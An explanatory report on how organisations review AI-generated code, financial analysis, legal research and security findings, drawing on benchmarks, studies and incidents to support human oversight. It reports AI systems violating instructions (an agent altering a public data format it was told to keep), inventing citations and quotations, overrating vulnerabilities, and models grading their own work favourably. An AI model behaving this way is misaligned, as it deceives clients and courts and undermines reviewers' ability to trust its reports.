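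*When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (Boonstra, 2026) describes a Google Cloud team with the same shortage of review capacity that Kerner's survey found. One reason for the shortage, according to 404 Media, is that reviewers struggle with code that nobody wrote and so nobody understands. In ordinary review, a colleague can explain why a line is there. An agent can produce an explanation, but the reviewer also has to check the explanation against the code.

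One of Google's own projects gives an idea of what such a review involves. In *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon*, Weale, Yang and Biernat (2026) describe two runs on the company's Agent Development Kit, open-source software for building agents. They asked the model to make the software faster without changing its public interface. In the first run, which took about two hours, Argon found real improvements, but it also attached code to the login component that subtly altered a public data format, contrary to the instruction. It had run only 216 nearby tests out of almost 17,000.

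For the second run, the team put its rules for contributors into the project and asked for a single pull request that the maintainers (the people who look after the software) would approve. It told the agent not to merge the request itself. Argon worked unattended for 11 hours. Three minutes before it finished, it found a bug in its own work and ran all 16,892 tests again. The pull request contained six optimisations in 32 files, of which the reviewers accepted two and rejected four. The two they accepted cut the preparation time in long sessions by about 40 per cent and made the software load 21 per cent faster.

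This evidence comes from a single project, which Google published to show off a new model. Maintainers can also reject a working optimisation if it adds too much complexity. Still, a reviewer who had relied on the tests would have approved all six. The second run also suggests that written rules make the reviewer's work easier. Adding rules changes the prompt, so a team should first try them on its fixed test set.

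Large pull requests are easier to review in parts. If each of six independent improvements has a 10 per cent chance of containing a serious flaw, the chance that all six are sound is 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent. A reviewer who must accept or reject them together will often hold back good improvements because of a bad one, or feel pressure to let the bad one through. The team should ask the agent for a separate pull request for each purpose. The reviewer can then match each edit to a short list of requirements and release the sound parts first, although the amount of code to read stays the same.

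### What reviewers find in AI-written code

Several studies have compared the code that passes a project's tests with the code its maintainers would accept. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR gave 18 real tasks from two open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests in 38 per cent of cases, but none of the passing solutions was ready to merge. The usual problems were missing tests, missing documentation and untidy code. METR estimated that a person would need 20 to 30 minutes to fix each passing solution.

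METR later asked maintainers to review AI-written solutions that had passed the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified, an older bug-fixing benchmark. The maintainers would have rejected about half of them, according to *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). The agents dated from between mid-2024 and late 2025, so the share is probably lower for the best models now. Still, a team that approves changes mainly on the basis of passing tests could let in many that a maintainer would reject.

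For current models, the best evidence comes from FrontierCode, a benchmark made by Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. It is meant to measure whether a maintainer would merge a model's work (Lu, Pan and colleagues, *Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). More than 20 open-source developers built the tasks from projects they maintain, each spending over 40 hours per task, and wrote the grading criteria. Some criteria are blocking, so a solution that fails any one of them scores zero.

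Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks than version 1.1 and 43 per cent more blocking criteria. Its reference solutions change 89 per cent more lines on average.

| Model | Score on version 1.1 | Score on version 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
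| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 per cent on the new version, the best result in the comparison Anthropic published when it launched the model.

Fable 5.2's score of 49.1 per cent is an average of points, not the share of its changes that a maintainer would merge. A solution that passes every blocking criterion can still lose points on the others, so the share of solutions that pass all the blocking criteria must be at least as high as the score. If every task counts equally, at most about 51 per cent of Fable 5.2's solutions failed a blocking criterion, and the true figure is probably lower. That is still a lot of rejected work for the best model in the comparison, but the tasks are deliberately difficult, and an organisation's everyday changes should pass more often.

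The table also helps in deciding which changes to review. Opus 5.5 and Argon were seven points apart on version 1.1 and 19 points apart on version 2.0. The newer criteria are also stricter, so task size may not be the only reason the gap grew. But a team that has found a model reliable on small fixes has not learned much about how it handles large ones, and should log error rates for small and large fixes separately.

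Many of the new criteria concern what Cognition calls thoroughness, meaning requirements that the agent should infer from the request and the existing code. For example, a user may report a bug in one part of a program when a similar part has the same bug. A model that fixes only the reported bug has done what the user literally asked, and a test for that bug will pass. During extra review, the reviewer of a bug fix should search the rest of the project for the same mistake, which often takes only a text search.

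These studies show more about what reviewers reject than about what they miss, but the construction of FrontierCode 2.0 gives a hint of the latter. In 80 per cent of its tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project originally accepted. Some of the differences may only adapt the task to the benchmark, but the quality checks frequently found subtle edge cases that the accepted version handled wrongly, including one security vulnerability. Experienced maintainers had missed those flaws under normal conditions. A company can't assume that its own reviewers will do better with three times as many changes to read, so it has to measure their catch rate by placing known errors, called seeded errors, among the changes.

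### Amazon's temporary approval rules

Amazon's 90-day "code safety reset" of March 2026 tightened approval for changes to about 335 critical systems. NDTV, citing Business Insider's report on internal documents, reported that two people had to review an engineer's work before a change went ahead, and that engineers had to use an internal tool for documentation and approval and an automated system that enforced Amazon's central reliability rules. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible, called the practices temporary and wrote that the company would also invest in "more durable solutions", which were to include both AI agents and checks that follow fixed rules.

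Two failures had happened shortly before. On 2 March customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, and Amazon reportedly lost 120,000 orders. Three days later it reportedly lost another 6.3 million. According to the internal documents, the second failure followed a change that went live without the formal documentation and approval process. So Amazon already had a procedure for such changes, but its systems did not stop someone from skipping it.

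The sources disagree about how far AI was to blame. Roytburg cites a Financial Times report that an internal Amazon document named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting the document was for. NDTV attributes the failure of 2 March partly to Q, Amazon's coding assistant. In its public reply, Amazon says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code. In the one incident where an engineer followed an AI tool's wrong advice, Amazon calls the cause "unrelated to AI" because its systems let the engineer's error spread too far. Both explanations can be true, since the bad advice started the failure and the weak safeguards made it worse.

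The other dispute is about whether junior and mid-level engineers need a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change. The Decoder, again following the Financial Times, reported that they now did, but Amazon told Fortune (2026) that they do not. This denial is compatible with the 90-day reset, because the reported rules depended on which system a change affected, not on whether AI had helped to write it. Amazon's public statement does not mention the reset. Amazon also introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems, but this followed an earlier, separate incident at AWS, its cloud business. Amazon blamed that incident on misconfigured access controls and did not describe the new rule as temporary.

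The sources agree that wrong advice from an AI tool contributed to one failure, and the internal documents describe stricter approval for a fixed period. None of this evidence shows that a model had changed or that AI-written code had become worse. There are also no figures on how many faulty changes the second reviewer stopped, so the case provides little evidence of whether such rules work. The 5 March failure is another reason to have the software enforce the second approval.

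## Checking financial analysis

A reviewer can rarely test a company valuation the way they can test code, by running it on inputs with known results, because usually nobody has worked out the same figure by another route. Panko (2007), in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*, calls this the oracle problem and considers it probably the most serious obstacle to testing spreadsheets by trying out inputs. The reviewer therefore has to follow how the AI arrived at the figure.

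### Five checks, in order

Reviewers start with the checks that need the least judgement. This saves time, because debating a growth rate is of little use until they have checked the starting cash flow.

**The reviewer should check every number the AI took from elsewhere against the original document**, such as the annual report, not against the AI's extract from it. This includes confirming what the number measures, which company and period it covers, and what unit it is in. The reviewer should mark any number without a source as an assumption. A different model can do some of this work if it can look up the original documents, as the AI reviewers in Lijo's experiment could.

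Invented sources can reach a paying client if nobody checks them. In 2025 Deloitte's Australian firm delivered a A$440,000 report on welfare compliance to the federal government. It cited academic papers that do not exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. A university researcher noticed the false references, Deloitte repaid part of its fee, and the corrected version disclosed the use of a language model. Anyone who had tried to open the cited papers would have found the problem. The report dealt with policy, but the same check applies to financial analysis.

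**Recalculation.** The reviewer reads every distinct formula and reproduces the results with a script or a fresh spreadsheet. A common fault is a typed number where a formula should be, which stays the same when the inputs change. Reading only the complicated formulas saves time, but Panko points out that the ordinary ones probably contain more errors in total because there are so many more of them. If an agent has edited an existing spreadsheet, the reviewer can enter last quarter's inputs and compare the results with last quarter's. Any difference comes from the edit, and someone should be able to explain it.

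**Reconciling the totals** means checking that related figures agree. The divisions' revenues, minus sales between divisions, should add up to the group's revenue. The closing cash in the cash flow statement should match the balance sheet, and the numbers in the written report should match the spreadsheet. This is the best of the five checks for finding omissions. If an agent leaves out a subsidiary with $30 million in revenue, every remaining formula still works, but the total is $30 million below the audited figure. Software that scans spreadsheets for errors would probably miss this, because there is no faulty cell to flag.

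**Assumptions and units.** The reviewer compares each assumption with past results from the company and its competitors, and checks whether the assumptions are consistent with each other. For example, fast growth with no spending on new capacity needs an explanation. The reviewer also checks that the analysis doesn't mix rates that include inflation with rates that exclude it.

The reviewer recalculates the figures on which the decision depends, of which there are usually only a few. They work from the source documents before looking at the AI's version, as with the notes for a code review.

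Many offices instead have a colleague quickly check whether the numbers seem reasonable. Panko found no evidence that this greatly reduces errors or that, as people often assume, it catches the most serious ones.

### A valuation with correct formulas and the wrong answer

Suppose a bank's client can buy a company for $175 million and wants to know whether it is worth that much. The AI takes the cash the company should generate in future, discounts each amount to its value today, and adds up the results. The discount rate, r, is the yearly return the buyer requires. At 9 per cent, $109 a year from now is worth $100 today.

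The company generated $10 million last year. Its cash flow will grow at a rate g for five years and at a lower rate h after that. In today's money, each of the first five years is worth k = (1 + g) / (1 + r) times the year before, so the value in millions is

value = 10 × (k + k² + k³ + k⁴ + k⁵) + 10 × k⁵ × (1 + h) / (r − h).

The first part covers the five years, and the second covers all later years. With g at 5 per cent, r at 9 per cent and h at 2 per cent, the two parts come to $44.76 million and $120.87 million. The company is worth about $165.6 million, so the client should not pay $175 million.

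In the company's business plan, revenue grows by 8 per cent a year but cash flow by only 5 per cent, because the company has to pay for new factories. The AI values the company using the 8 per cent rate instead of the 5 per cent rate. This raises the estimated value to $187.8 million, so the client appears to be getting a bargain of almost $13 million when it is actually overpaying by more than $9 million.

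Recalculation gives the same $187.8 million, and all the totals agree. A hurried reviewer who searches the plan for "8 per cent" will find it. A reviewer will catch the error only by checking which line of the plan the number belongs to, or by asking how cash flow can grow as fast as revenue while the company is building factories.

Other mistakes in a single input do as much damage or more.

| Mistake | Value | Too high by |
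|---|---|---|
| None | $165.6 million | |
| Growth of 8% instead of 5% for five years | $187.8 million | 13% |
| Later growth of 3% instead of 2% | $187.2 million | 13% |
| Discount rate of 8% instead of 9% | $193.6 million | 17% |
| Discount rate without 2% inflation (about 6.9%), growth rates with it | $239.5 million | 45% |

Each of these would lead the client to buy. The later years account for 73 per cent of the value, so one extra percentage point of growth in them matters about as much as three points in the first five years. A reviewer short of time should therefore start with the discount rate and the later growth rate, even though the five-year forecast takes up most of the spreadsheet.

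The right discount rate can't be looked up, and two competent analysts might choose 8.5 and 9.5 per cent. But the reviewer can work out how far an input has to move to change the decision. If the other inputs are right, the company is worth $175 million once five-year growth reaches about 6.3 per cent. The reviewer can then judge whether growth above that level is realistic, which is easier than choosing an exact figure. The decision changes at a discount rate of about 8.6 per cent, which is within the range on which analysts disagree. The client should know this too, since the verdict on the purchase depends on a choice between two defensible rates.

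### How many errors people find

*Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 1999) reports the best-known experiment on checking spreadsheets. Sixty students inspected a spreadsheet containing eight seeded errors, first alone and then in twenty groups of three. Students working alone caught 63 per cent of the errors, and groups caught 83 per cent. If the three members' misses had been unrelated, the expected figure for groups would have been 95 per cent. The students were overconfident when they worked alone. Working in groups helped most with the errors that were hardest to see.

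The meetings only pooled errors that the three members had already found, and one group left one out. A later experiment, *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008), had no meetings. It combined the individual results of every possible set of three students and arrived at 81 per cent. Three reviewers can therefore work separately and merge their lists, which is easier to arrange than a meeting.

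The value of additional reviewers depends on what else they could review. According to *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), Panko's students needed about 45 minutes to check a spreadsheet with about 20 different formulas. At that pace, one reviewer finds about five of the eight errors in 45 minutes, and two more reviewers find between one and two more in a combined hour and a half. If other high-impact spreadsheets have not yet been reviewed, the additional reviewers will find more errors there. Three reviewers make sense for the valuation behind a large deal, where finding one more error can pay for weeks of review.

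Even experienced reviewers miss many spreadsheet errors. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports an average catch rate of 60 per cent across nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants. In one study it reviews, by Anderson, experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 errors. Fewer than 60 per cent of the developers caught even the simplest errors, three errors had catch rates below 10 per cent, and nobody found all 14. In another, by Galletta and colleagues, people with more spreadsheet experience finished sooner but found no more errors. Panko also warns that reviewers are especially bad at noticing omissions, which overcaution tends to produce.

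Participants in these experiments were asked to look for errors in spreadsheets that people had made. An analyst who receives a polished valuation from an AI an hour before a meeting is in a worse position to find them. The wrong growth rate in the example may also be harder to find than a faulty formula, because the cell contains a plausible number and nothing else in the spreadsheet contradicts it. A bank should treat 60 per cent as a starting guess for its own catch rate and replace it with a measured figure as soon as it can.

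People also make mistakes when they rebuild figures. In 14 laboratory studies that Panko lists, people working alone got an average of 3.9 per cent of spreadsheet cells wrong. At that rate, a rebuild with ten formulas has about a one-in-three chance of containing an error. When the reviewer's figure differs from the AI's, someone should find out why before replacing either.

### What US bank supervisors expect

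Banks relied on statistical models long before language models existed, for example to estimate how many borrowers would default, and their supervisors have written about what to do when such a model goes wrong. The Federal Reserve issued the current American text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, jointly with two other regulators on 17 April 2026. An accompanying bulletin from one of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew the version that had applied since 2011. The bulletin is titled *Model Risk Management* (2026).

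If a model no longer performs as expected, the guidance suggests that the bank may need to adjust it, rebuild it or apply an overlay, which is a correction to the model's results. For example, a bank whose model has been underestimating loan losses by a tenth might raise each estimate to compensate until it has a better model. An overlay works when the errors all go in the same direction, but it is little use for a language model that misreads one annual report and leaves a subsidiary out of the next.

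The advice on models that a bank has to use before it has finished testing them fits an unexplained change better, because if a bank's AI seems to have changed, its earlier tests may no longer apply. An urgent business need can justify using a model before testing is finished, but the bank should then tell the people concerned about the model's limitations and decide on controls, such as restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. After an unexplained change, the bank could let the AI collect figures for valuations but not choose growth or discount rates, have a person check every valuation before release, and repeat its tests before lifting either restriction.

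The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are objective and have enough influence to get things changed. A banker who wants the deal to go through is therefore a poor choice of reviewer, however skilled. Reviewers also need the authority to stop a valuation from going out.

However, the guidance explicitly excludes generative AI, the kind that writes text or code, and agentic AI, because both are new and changing quickly. It is also not binding on any bank, and is expected to be most relevant to those with more than $30 billion in assets. Banks are still responsible for the excluded tools. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reads the exclusion as leaving them under the general expectations for risk management, and a note in the guidance says that banks' own risk management practices should determine the controls.

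The guidance defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates, and it excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic. An elaborate valuation spreadsheet could therefore count as a model, even though the AI that filled it in does not.

In November the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's new name for AI, announced a framework for examiners that covers the AI systems the April guidance had left out. The framework ties the strength of controls to the harm that a failure could do. For example, a simple program with authority to start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents (OCC, 2026).

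*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists what examiners may look at. Before a bank introduces a system and after any material change, it may record which circumstances require human review or suspension. For riskier uses, it may also test how it would suspend the system and carry on without it. The firm stresses that the framework creates no new requirements for banks. A bank still has good reason to write down why it began extra review, what the review covers and when it will end, because an examiner may ask.

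The rules on outside suppliers may also change. Four federal agencies have proposed new guidance on managing these suppliers, and Newsroom America's *OCC and Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Guidance* (2026) reports that the public can comment until 16 December 2026.

### Why a bank cannot validate an outside model in the usual way

Supervisors use the term "validation" for testing whether a model works as it should and where its limits are. Part of validation is examining the model's design, assumptions and development data, which a bank can do for a credit model that its own staff built. The April guidance acknowledges that vendors may not hand over the code, data or method, but still expects banks to understand the models they buy. With a large language model, even full access would leave much unexplained, because an analyst can't learn why the model produced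 8 per cent instead of 5 by reading the billions of numbers inside it.

Another part compares the model's results with what later happened. A bank that predicted 200 defaults among its borrowers can count the actual defaults a year later. A five-year growth forecast takes five years to check, and by then the vendor will probably have retired the model that produced it. Much of a language model's output, such as a paragraph on a company's competitors, contains no prediction to check.

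Validation also assumes that the model stays the same until the bank decides to change it, but a bank cannot count on this with a vendor's language model. McKenzie (2026), in *Banks are outsourcing their AI strategies to their vendors*, argues that banks are becoming accountable for systems they did not design and cannot see into, and should ask their vendors harder questions. For example, a bank could ask for advance notice of changes and the right to stay on an older version while it tests the new one.

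The bank can still test the work itself. According to the guidance, comparing a model with others may be more practical than examining its theory. The bank can give two vendors' models the same past valuations from its fixed test set and have analysts who know the correct inputs grade the results. This shows how well the models handle the bank's kind of work. The result holds only for the versions tested, so the bank has to repeat the comparison while a change remains unexplained.

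## Checking legal work

Legal work is easier to check than a valuation in one respect. Courts and governments publish judgments and statutes, so a reviewer can compare most of what an AI writes about the law with the original text. How long a check takes depends on the kind of error. A reviewer can discover in a minute that a case does not exist, but a specialist may need an afternoon to find a case that the AI should have mentioned.

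### Five kinds of error

The table lists errors from easiest to hardest to find. An authority is a judgment, statute or other source that a lawyer cites to support a point.

| Error | Check | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority that does not exist | Look up its name and citation number in an official database | A paralegal or a script |
| False quotation | Search the original for the exact words and read the sentences around them | A paralegal |
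| Real case that does not support the claim | Read the judgment, write down what the court decided, and compare | A lawyer, and for fine distinctions one who knows the field |
| Outdated law | Search for later decisions and amendments | A paralegal can run the search, but a lawyer has to judge the results |
| Omitted contrary authority or contract clause | Research the question afresh, or read the whole contract, before opening the draft | A lawyer who knows the field |

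A reviewer has to check that a citation's case name and number lead to the same case. The High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025) deals with two English lawsuits in which lawyers had relied on false authorities. In one of them, a barrister cited an invented homelessness case under the number of a real judgment about whether a charity owed business rates. A reviewer who looked up only the number would have found a judgment and might not have noticed that the cited case didn't exist.

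An accurate quotation from a judgment can still mislead. Judges often set out an argument at length before rejecting it, so the quoted words may be part of that argument rather than the judge's own view.

Lawyers find outdated law with a citator, a service that lists later decisions that followed, criticised or overruled a case. The reviewer has to interpret its warnings, because a later court may have rejected one part of a judgment and left alone the part the brief relies on. The reviewer also has to check which version of a statute applies. A dispute about events in 2023 may depend on the text in force then, even if parliament has since changed it.

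Omissions are the hardest errors to find because the draft contains nothing to look up. In court work, an omission can also breach a lawyer's duties, since English solicitors must tell the court about relevant authorities they know of that are likely to affect the outcome. The reviewer should therefore start from the legal question and search for the strongest cases for the other side before reading the AI's answer.

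In contract work, the reviewer starts from the contract. Suppose a client is buying a company and wants to know whether its largest customer can leave after the sale. The AI's summary mentions no such right, and a search of the contract for "change of control", the usual heading, finds nothing. But one clause forbids either side from assigning the contract without the other's consent, and a definition thirty pages earlier says that "assignment" includes selling most of a company's shares. A lawyer who has worked on acquisitions would read the definitions to catch this, but a careful newcomer with a checklist of headings would probably approve the summary.

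### A real case that proves something else

In the homelessness claim in *Ayinde*, for example, a man had asked the council for temporary housing while it reviewed its decision that he was not in priority need. His barrister wrote that section 188(3) of the Housing Act 1996 "requires" councils to provide this, and cited five cases in support that do not exist. The barrister later told the court that one of them should have been *Kelly v Birmingham*, a real decision from 2009, but accepted that *Kelly* concerned section 188(1). The barrister denied using AI for the research, and the court never established where the false cases came from.

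Suppose an AI drafts the same argument and cites *Kelly* from the start. The reviewer looks up the case and finds that the name and number are correct. The draft contains no quotation to check. A firm that checks only whether its citations are genuine would then file the document.

The reviewer then reads the judgment and finds that it is about subsection (1), which covers people whose applications the council is still deciding. This client's application has already failed and he is waiting for a review, so subsection (3) applies. The two subsections are easy to confuse because both deal with temporary housing and are only a few lines apart. But the council has a duty to provide housing under subsection (1), while under subsection (3) it "may" do so. The draft therefore misstates the law, and replacing *Kelly* with another case would not fix it.

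Any competent lawyer could get this far in perhaps half an hour, but rebuilding the argument takes someone who knows housing law. They would argue that the council had a choice and made it unlawfully, and would expect to see *Ex parte Mohammed*, a 1997 decision on what councils must weigh when they make that choice. A reviewer from another field could correct the citation without noticing that this case was missing.

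### Why reviewers should spend more time reading

Many lawyers still think of AI errors mainly as invented cases. In 2023 Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews, tried to find every work it cited, and found that 55 per cent of the citations were fake. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. These models rarely invented a citation, though some others still invent them. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a commentary on the study, describes the leading models' rate of invented citations as at or approaching zero.

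Queen and Zou retested 50 widely cited findings, including that models invent citations, on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They call a finding expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remains. The citation finding was one of 22 that had expired, while the finding that models hallucinate (make plausible but false statements) in niche fields had only weakened. The citation test used academic literature reviews, and legal research on an obscure point may be closer to the niche fields. A finding can also count as expired when some models still show the effect strongly, so a firm has to test the model it uses.

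The fall in invented citations changes how reviewers can best use their time. Suppose that looking up a citation takes one minute and always exposes a fake, while reading a case to see whether it supports the claim takes ten minutes and exposes 70 per cent of misuses. If 55 per cent of citations are fake, an hour of looking them up finds 33. If only one in a thousand is fake, the same hour finds 0.06 on average, or one fake in about 17 hours. If 3 per cent of citations are real cases that do not support the claim, an hour of reading finds 6 × 0.03 × 0.7 = 0.126 misuses on average, or one in about eight hours. On these assumed rates, reading cases finds about twice as many errors per hour as looking up citations, and it also confirms that the cases exist.

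The other lawsuit in *Ayinde*, an £89.4 million claim against a Qatari bank, had both problems. A court assistant listed 45 citations. The client had gathered them with public AI tools and search engines, and his solicitor had not checked them. Eighteen of the cases did not exist. Looking up every citation would have removed those but left 27 real cases, many of which did not contain the quoted words or did not support the argument.

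Tools made for lawyers reduce the risk of invented cases by first searching a legal database and giving the model the texts they find, but they still make errors. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, in which such tools hallucinated in 17 to 33 per cent of answers. The researchers put more than 200 legal questions to products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a source that did not support it, so these figures include subtler errors as well as invented cases.

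Those tests date from 2024, and the rates may be quite different for today's products. Published tests usually cover older models. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications comparing language models and found that the median model was 474 days old when the comparison appeared online. A law firm therefore learns more about its current error rate from grading its AI's answers to a fixed test set of its own than from published figures.

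A firm could have another model do the first round of checks, but it needs to know what mistakes that model tends to make. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested language models on spotting invented academic references. Every model flagged far more genuine references as fake when the papers were from 2024 and 2025 than when they were from 2021 to 2023. If the same happens with judgments, most of the checker's false alarms will be about the newest cases, and staff may learn to ignore its warnings about them. A plain database search avoids this problem once the database includes the judgment.

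A suspect model is a poor check on its own work. In *Mata v Avianca*, an American case from 2023, a lawyer cited cases that nobody could find, then asked ChatGPT to summarise them and gave the court the results. Current models may be better at reporting that a case does not exist. But Queen and Zou found that models used as graders favour their own work, and that this bias has grown since researchers first reported it.

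### The duty to verify

Lawyers must check legal research done by AI whether or not they suspect that the model has changed. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies the existing duty of competence to generative AI. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. A firm with a specific reason to doubt its model would therefore have trouble arguing that its usual checking was still enough.

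English law is more specific about how to check. In *Ayinde* the High Court held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources before using it to advise clients or argue in court. It named the government's legislation database, the National Archives' collection of judgments, the official Law Reports and the databases of reputable publishers. The duty also applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research. Managing partners and heads of chambers must take practical measures to make sure their lawyers comply, and a court may ask whether they took them. Sanctions range from public criticism and costs orders to contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, referral to the police.

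The High Court also considered advice from a tax tribunal, given in a case where the appellant had used AI and cited genuine cases that did not support his argument. The tribunal had suggested asking the tool not to answer when unsure and to list the weaknesses of the argument. The High Court doubted that either would reduce the risk much. The tribunal had also suggested asking for the specific paragraph of each authority, and the High Court did not criticise this. Requesting the paragraph is worth doing because it shortens the reviewer's search, although the paragraph the AI gives may also be wrong.

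UNC Law Library reports that in 2026 one American state changed its court rules so that filings must include verification that the authorities they cite exist and are accurately cited. UK Human Rights Blog's *Another cautionary tale about AI “hallucinations” in legal research* (2026) describes an English case in which the judge thought a lawyer had shown a serious lack of care but had probably not been dishonest. The blog stresses that the duty to verify matters for correspondence as well as court submissions.

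Courts keep finding breaches. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public list of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It had 1,333 entries in April 2026, according to Mukunda's *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI’s Hype* (2026), and 2,184 by 10 October, according to Vaquill, a company that writes about legal AI. That is an increase of about five a day. Of the October entries, 1,492 were from the United States.

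This growth is compatible with Queen and Zou's result. More people now use AI for legal documents, some of them use weaker models, and courts often rule months after a filing. Many entries involve people without a lawyer. The list also over-represents the errors that are easiest to prove. *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases* analysed 342 entries, 91 per cent of which involved invented cases or citations. An opponent can expose an invented case by searching for it and finding nothing, but has to read a real case to show that it doesn't support the claim. Subtler errors therefore probably make up a larger share of AI errors in court filings than the list suggests.

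Extra review comes on top of the duty to check every citation in a filing. A firm that reads a random fifth of its AI-assisted briefs learns roughly how often the model errs, but its lawyers must still verify the citations in the rest. Because every citation is already checked, extra review can only make those checks more thorough, for example by having a second lawyer read each important case or search separately for contrary authority. For work that the firm usually only samples, such as internal notes on documents, extra review can also increase the share that is checked. When the extra review ends, the firm's ordinary checks must still satisfy the duty.

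### What law firms changed after an incident

Gordon Rees, a large American firm, tightened its checks after one of its lawyers filed AI-generated citations in a hospital's bankruptcy case. The firm reimbursed the other side for more than $55,000 in legal fees. In September 2025 it adopted a policy requiring a review of every brief to confirm that the cases are valid and the citations accurate, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bankruptcy Judge Reprimands Ex-Gordon Rees Lawyer for AI Citations*. According to Law360, the review covers the entire brief and includes checking whether the cases "are still good law". The firm also updated its AI policy, expanded training and had regional and office managers tell all its lawyers about the new rules and the case that led to them.

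As described, the policy covers the authorities a brief cites, so it would not find one that the brief leaves out. This matters because the lawyer was working outside her field. According to the court, as quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, she admitted that she had taken the case to help a friend and had little experience of such matters. A cite-checker could have caught the false citations, but judging whether the brief made the right argument would have taken a bankruptcy lawyer.

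Another firm, Butler Snow, had its old work rechecked after a federal judge removed three of its lawyers from a case in 2025 over five false citations, some of them to real cases that did not support the claim. The firm hired outside lawyers to check every citation in cases in Alabama's federal courts, and in the appeals court above them, that had involved any of the five lawyers who signed the motion at issue, going back to April 2023. According to ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers*, 28 lawyers reviewed more than 2,400 citations. At ten minutes each, that would take 400 hours. One partner said the false citations came from his use of ChatGPT, so Butler Snow had reason to limit the search to those five lawyers. If a firm suspects the model itself, it has to check the work of everyone who used it, but it can usually start from a much later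 date.

Rules alone did not prevent AI errors at Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading American law firm. Its lawyers must complete two training modules, which teach them to "trust nothing and verify everything", before they can use generative AI, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case*. In April 2026 the firm apologised to a New York bankruptcy judge for an emergency motion. Canadian Lawyer's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors* reports that the AI had invented citations and misquoted authorities. The lawyers who drafted the motion had not followed the firm's AI policy, and a second review also missed the errors.

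A second review is of little use if the reviewer assumes the first person looked everything up. Firms can guard against this by requiring the drafter to attach a copy of every authority, with the relevant passage marked, before the reviewer begins. In *Ayinde* the council's lawyers could not find the five cases, and the barrister never produced copies when her own side asked. If the law centre that instructed her had required copies before filing, it would have discovered the problem before the court was involved. At the time it did not check the citations of the barristers it hired, but its chief executive has since told staff to check them all.

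## Checking security work

In security work, as in legal work, omissions are the hardest errors to find. Security staff use AI for three tasks that each need their own check: searching for vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use), writing patches and settings that close them, and sorting alerts from monitoring software.

| Output | Human check | Error that is easy to overlook |
|---|---|---|
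| Reported vulnerability | Reproduce it in a test environment | A flaw that the model did not report |
| Patch or new setting | Confirm that it removes the flaw and that the service still works | A patch that stops one symptom and leaves the cause |
| Sorted alerts | Investigate a sample of closed alerts afresh; have a second person approve any action that changes access or shuts a system down | A real attack closed as harmless |

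### Reported vulnerabilities

The reviewer tries to reproduce the reported fault on a copy of the system with the same version and settings as the live one. The copy should hold no customer data and have no connection to the live system, because the suspect model also wrote the demonstration program that comes with many reports. If the fault appears, the reviewer checks whether it could occur under settings that people really use, judges its severity before looking at the model's rating, and searches for an existing fix. If it does not appear, a second person should try before the team records the report as false, since the copy may differ from the live system.

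Anthropic uses similar steps in Project Glasswing, where it and about 50 partners search important software for flaws with Claude Mythos Preview. By May 2026, people had checked 1,752 findings in open-source software that the model had rated high or critical. Six independent security firms did most of this work. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), 1,587 of the findings (90.6 per cent) were real, but only 1,094 (62.4 per cent) deserved a high or critical rating. A team that checked only whether each flaw existed would have left the other 493 real flaws rated too high.

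The maintainers of curl, a free data transfer program with an estimated 30 billion installations, disagreed with the AI far more often. On 5 November 2026 they received 45 claimed vulnerabilities from a scanning service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity, 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its proposed patch would have created the vulnerability it described.

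Of the 45 reports, 41 pointed to a real problem, but only five (11 per cent) pointed to a vulnerability. The maintainers had recently raised their threshold for calling something a vulnerability, which may partly explain why 80 per cent of these reports were "just a bug", compared with about 43 per cent earlier in the year. A company doing extra review should keep its threshold fixed, or it may think the model has got worse when its reviewers have only become stricter.

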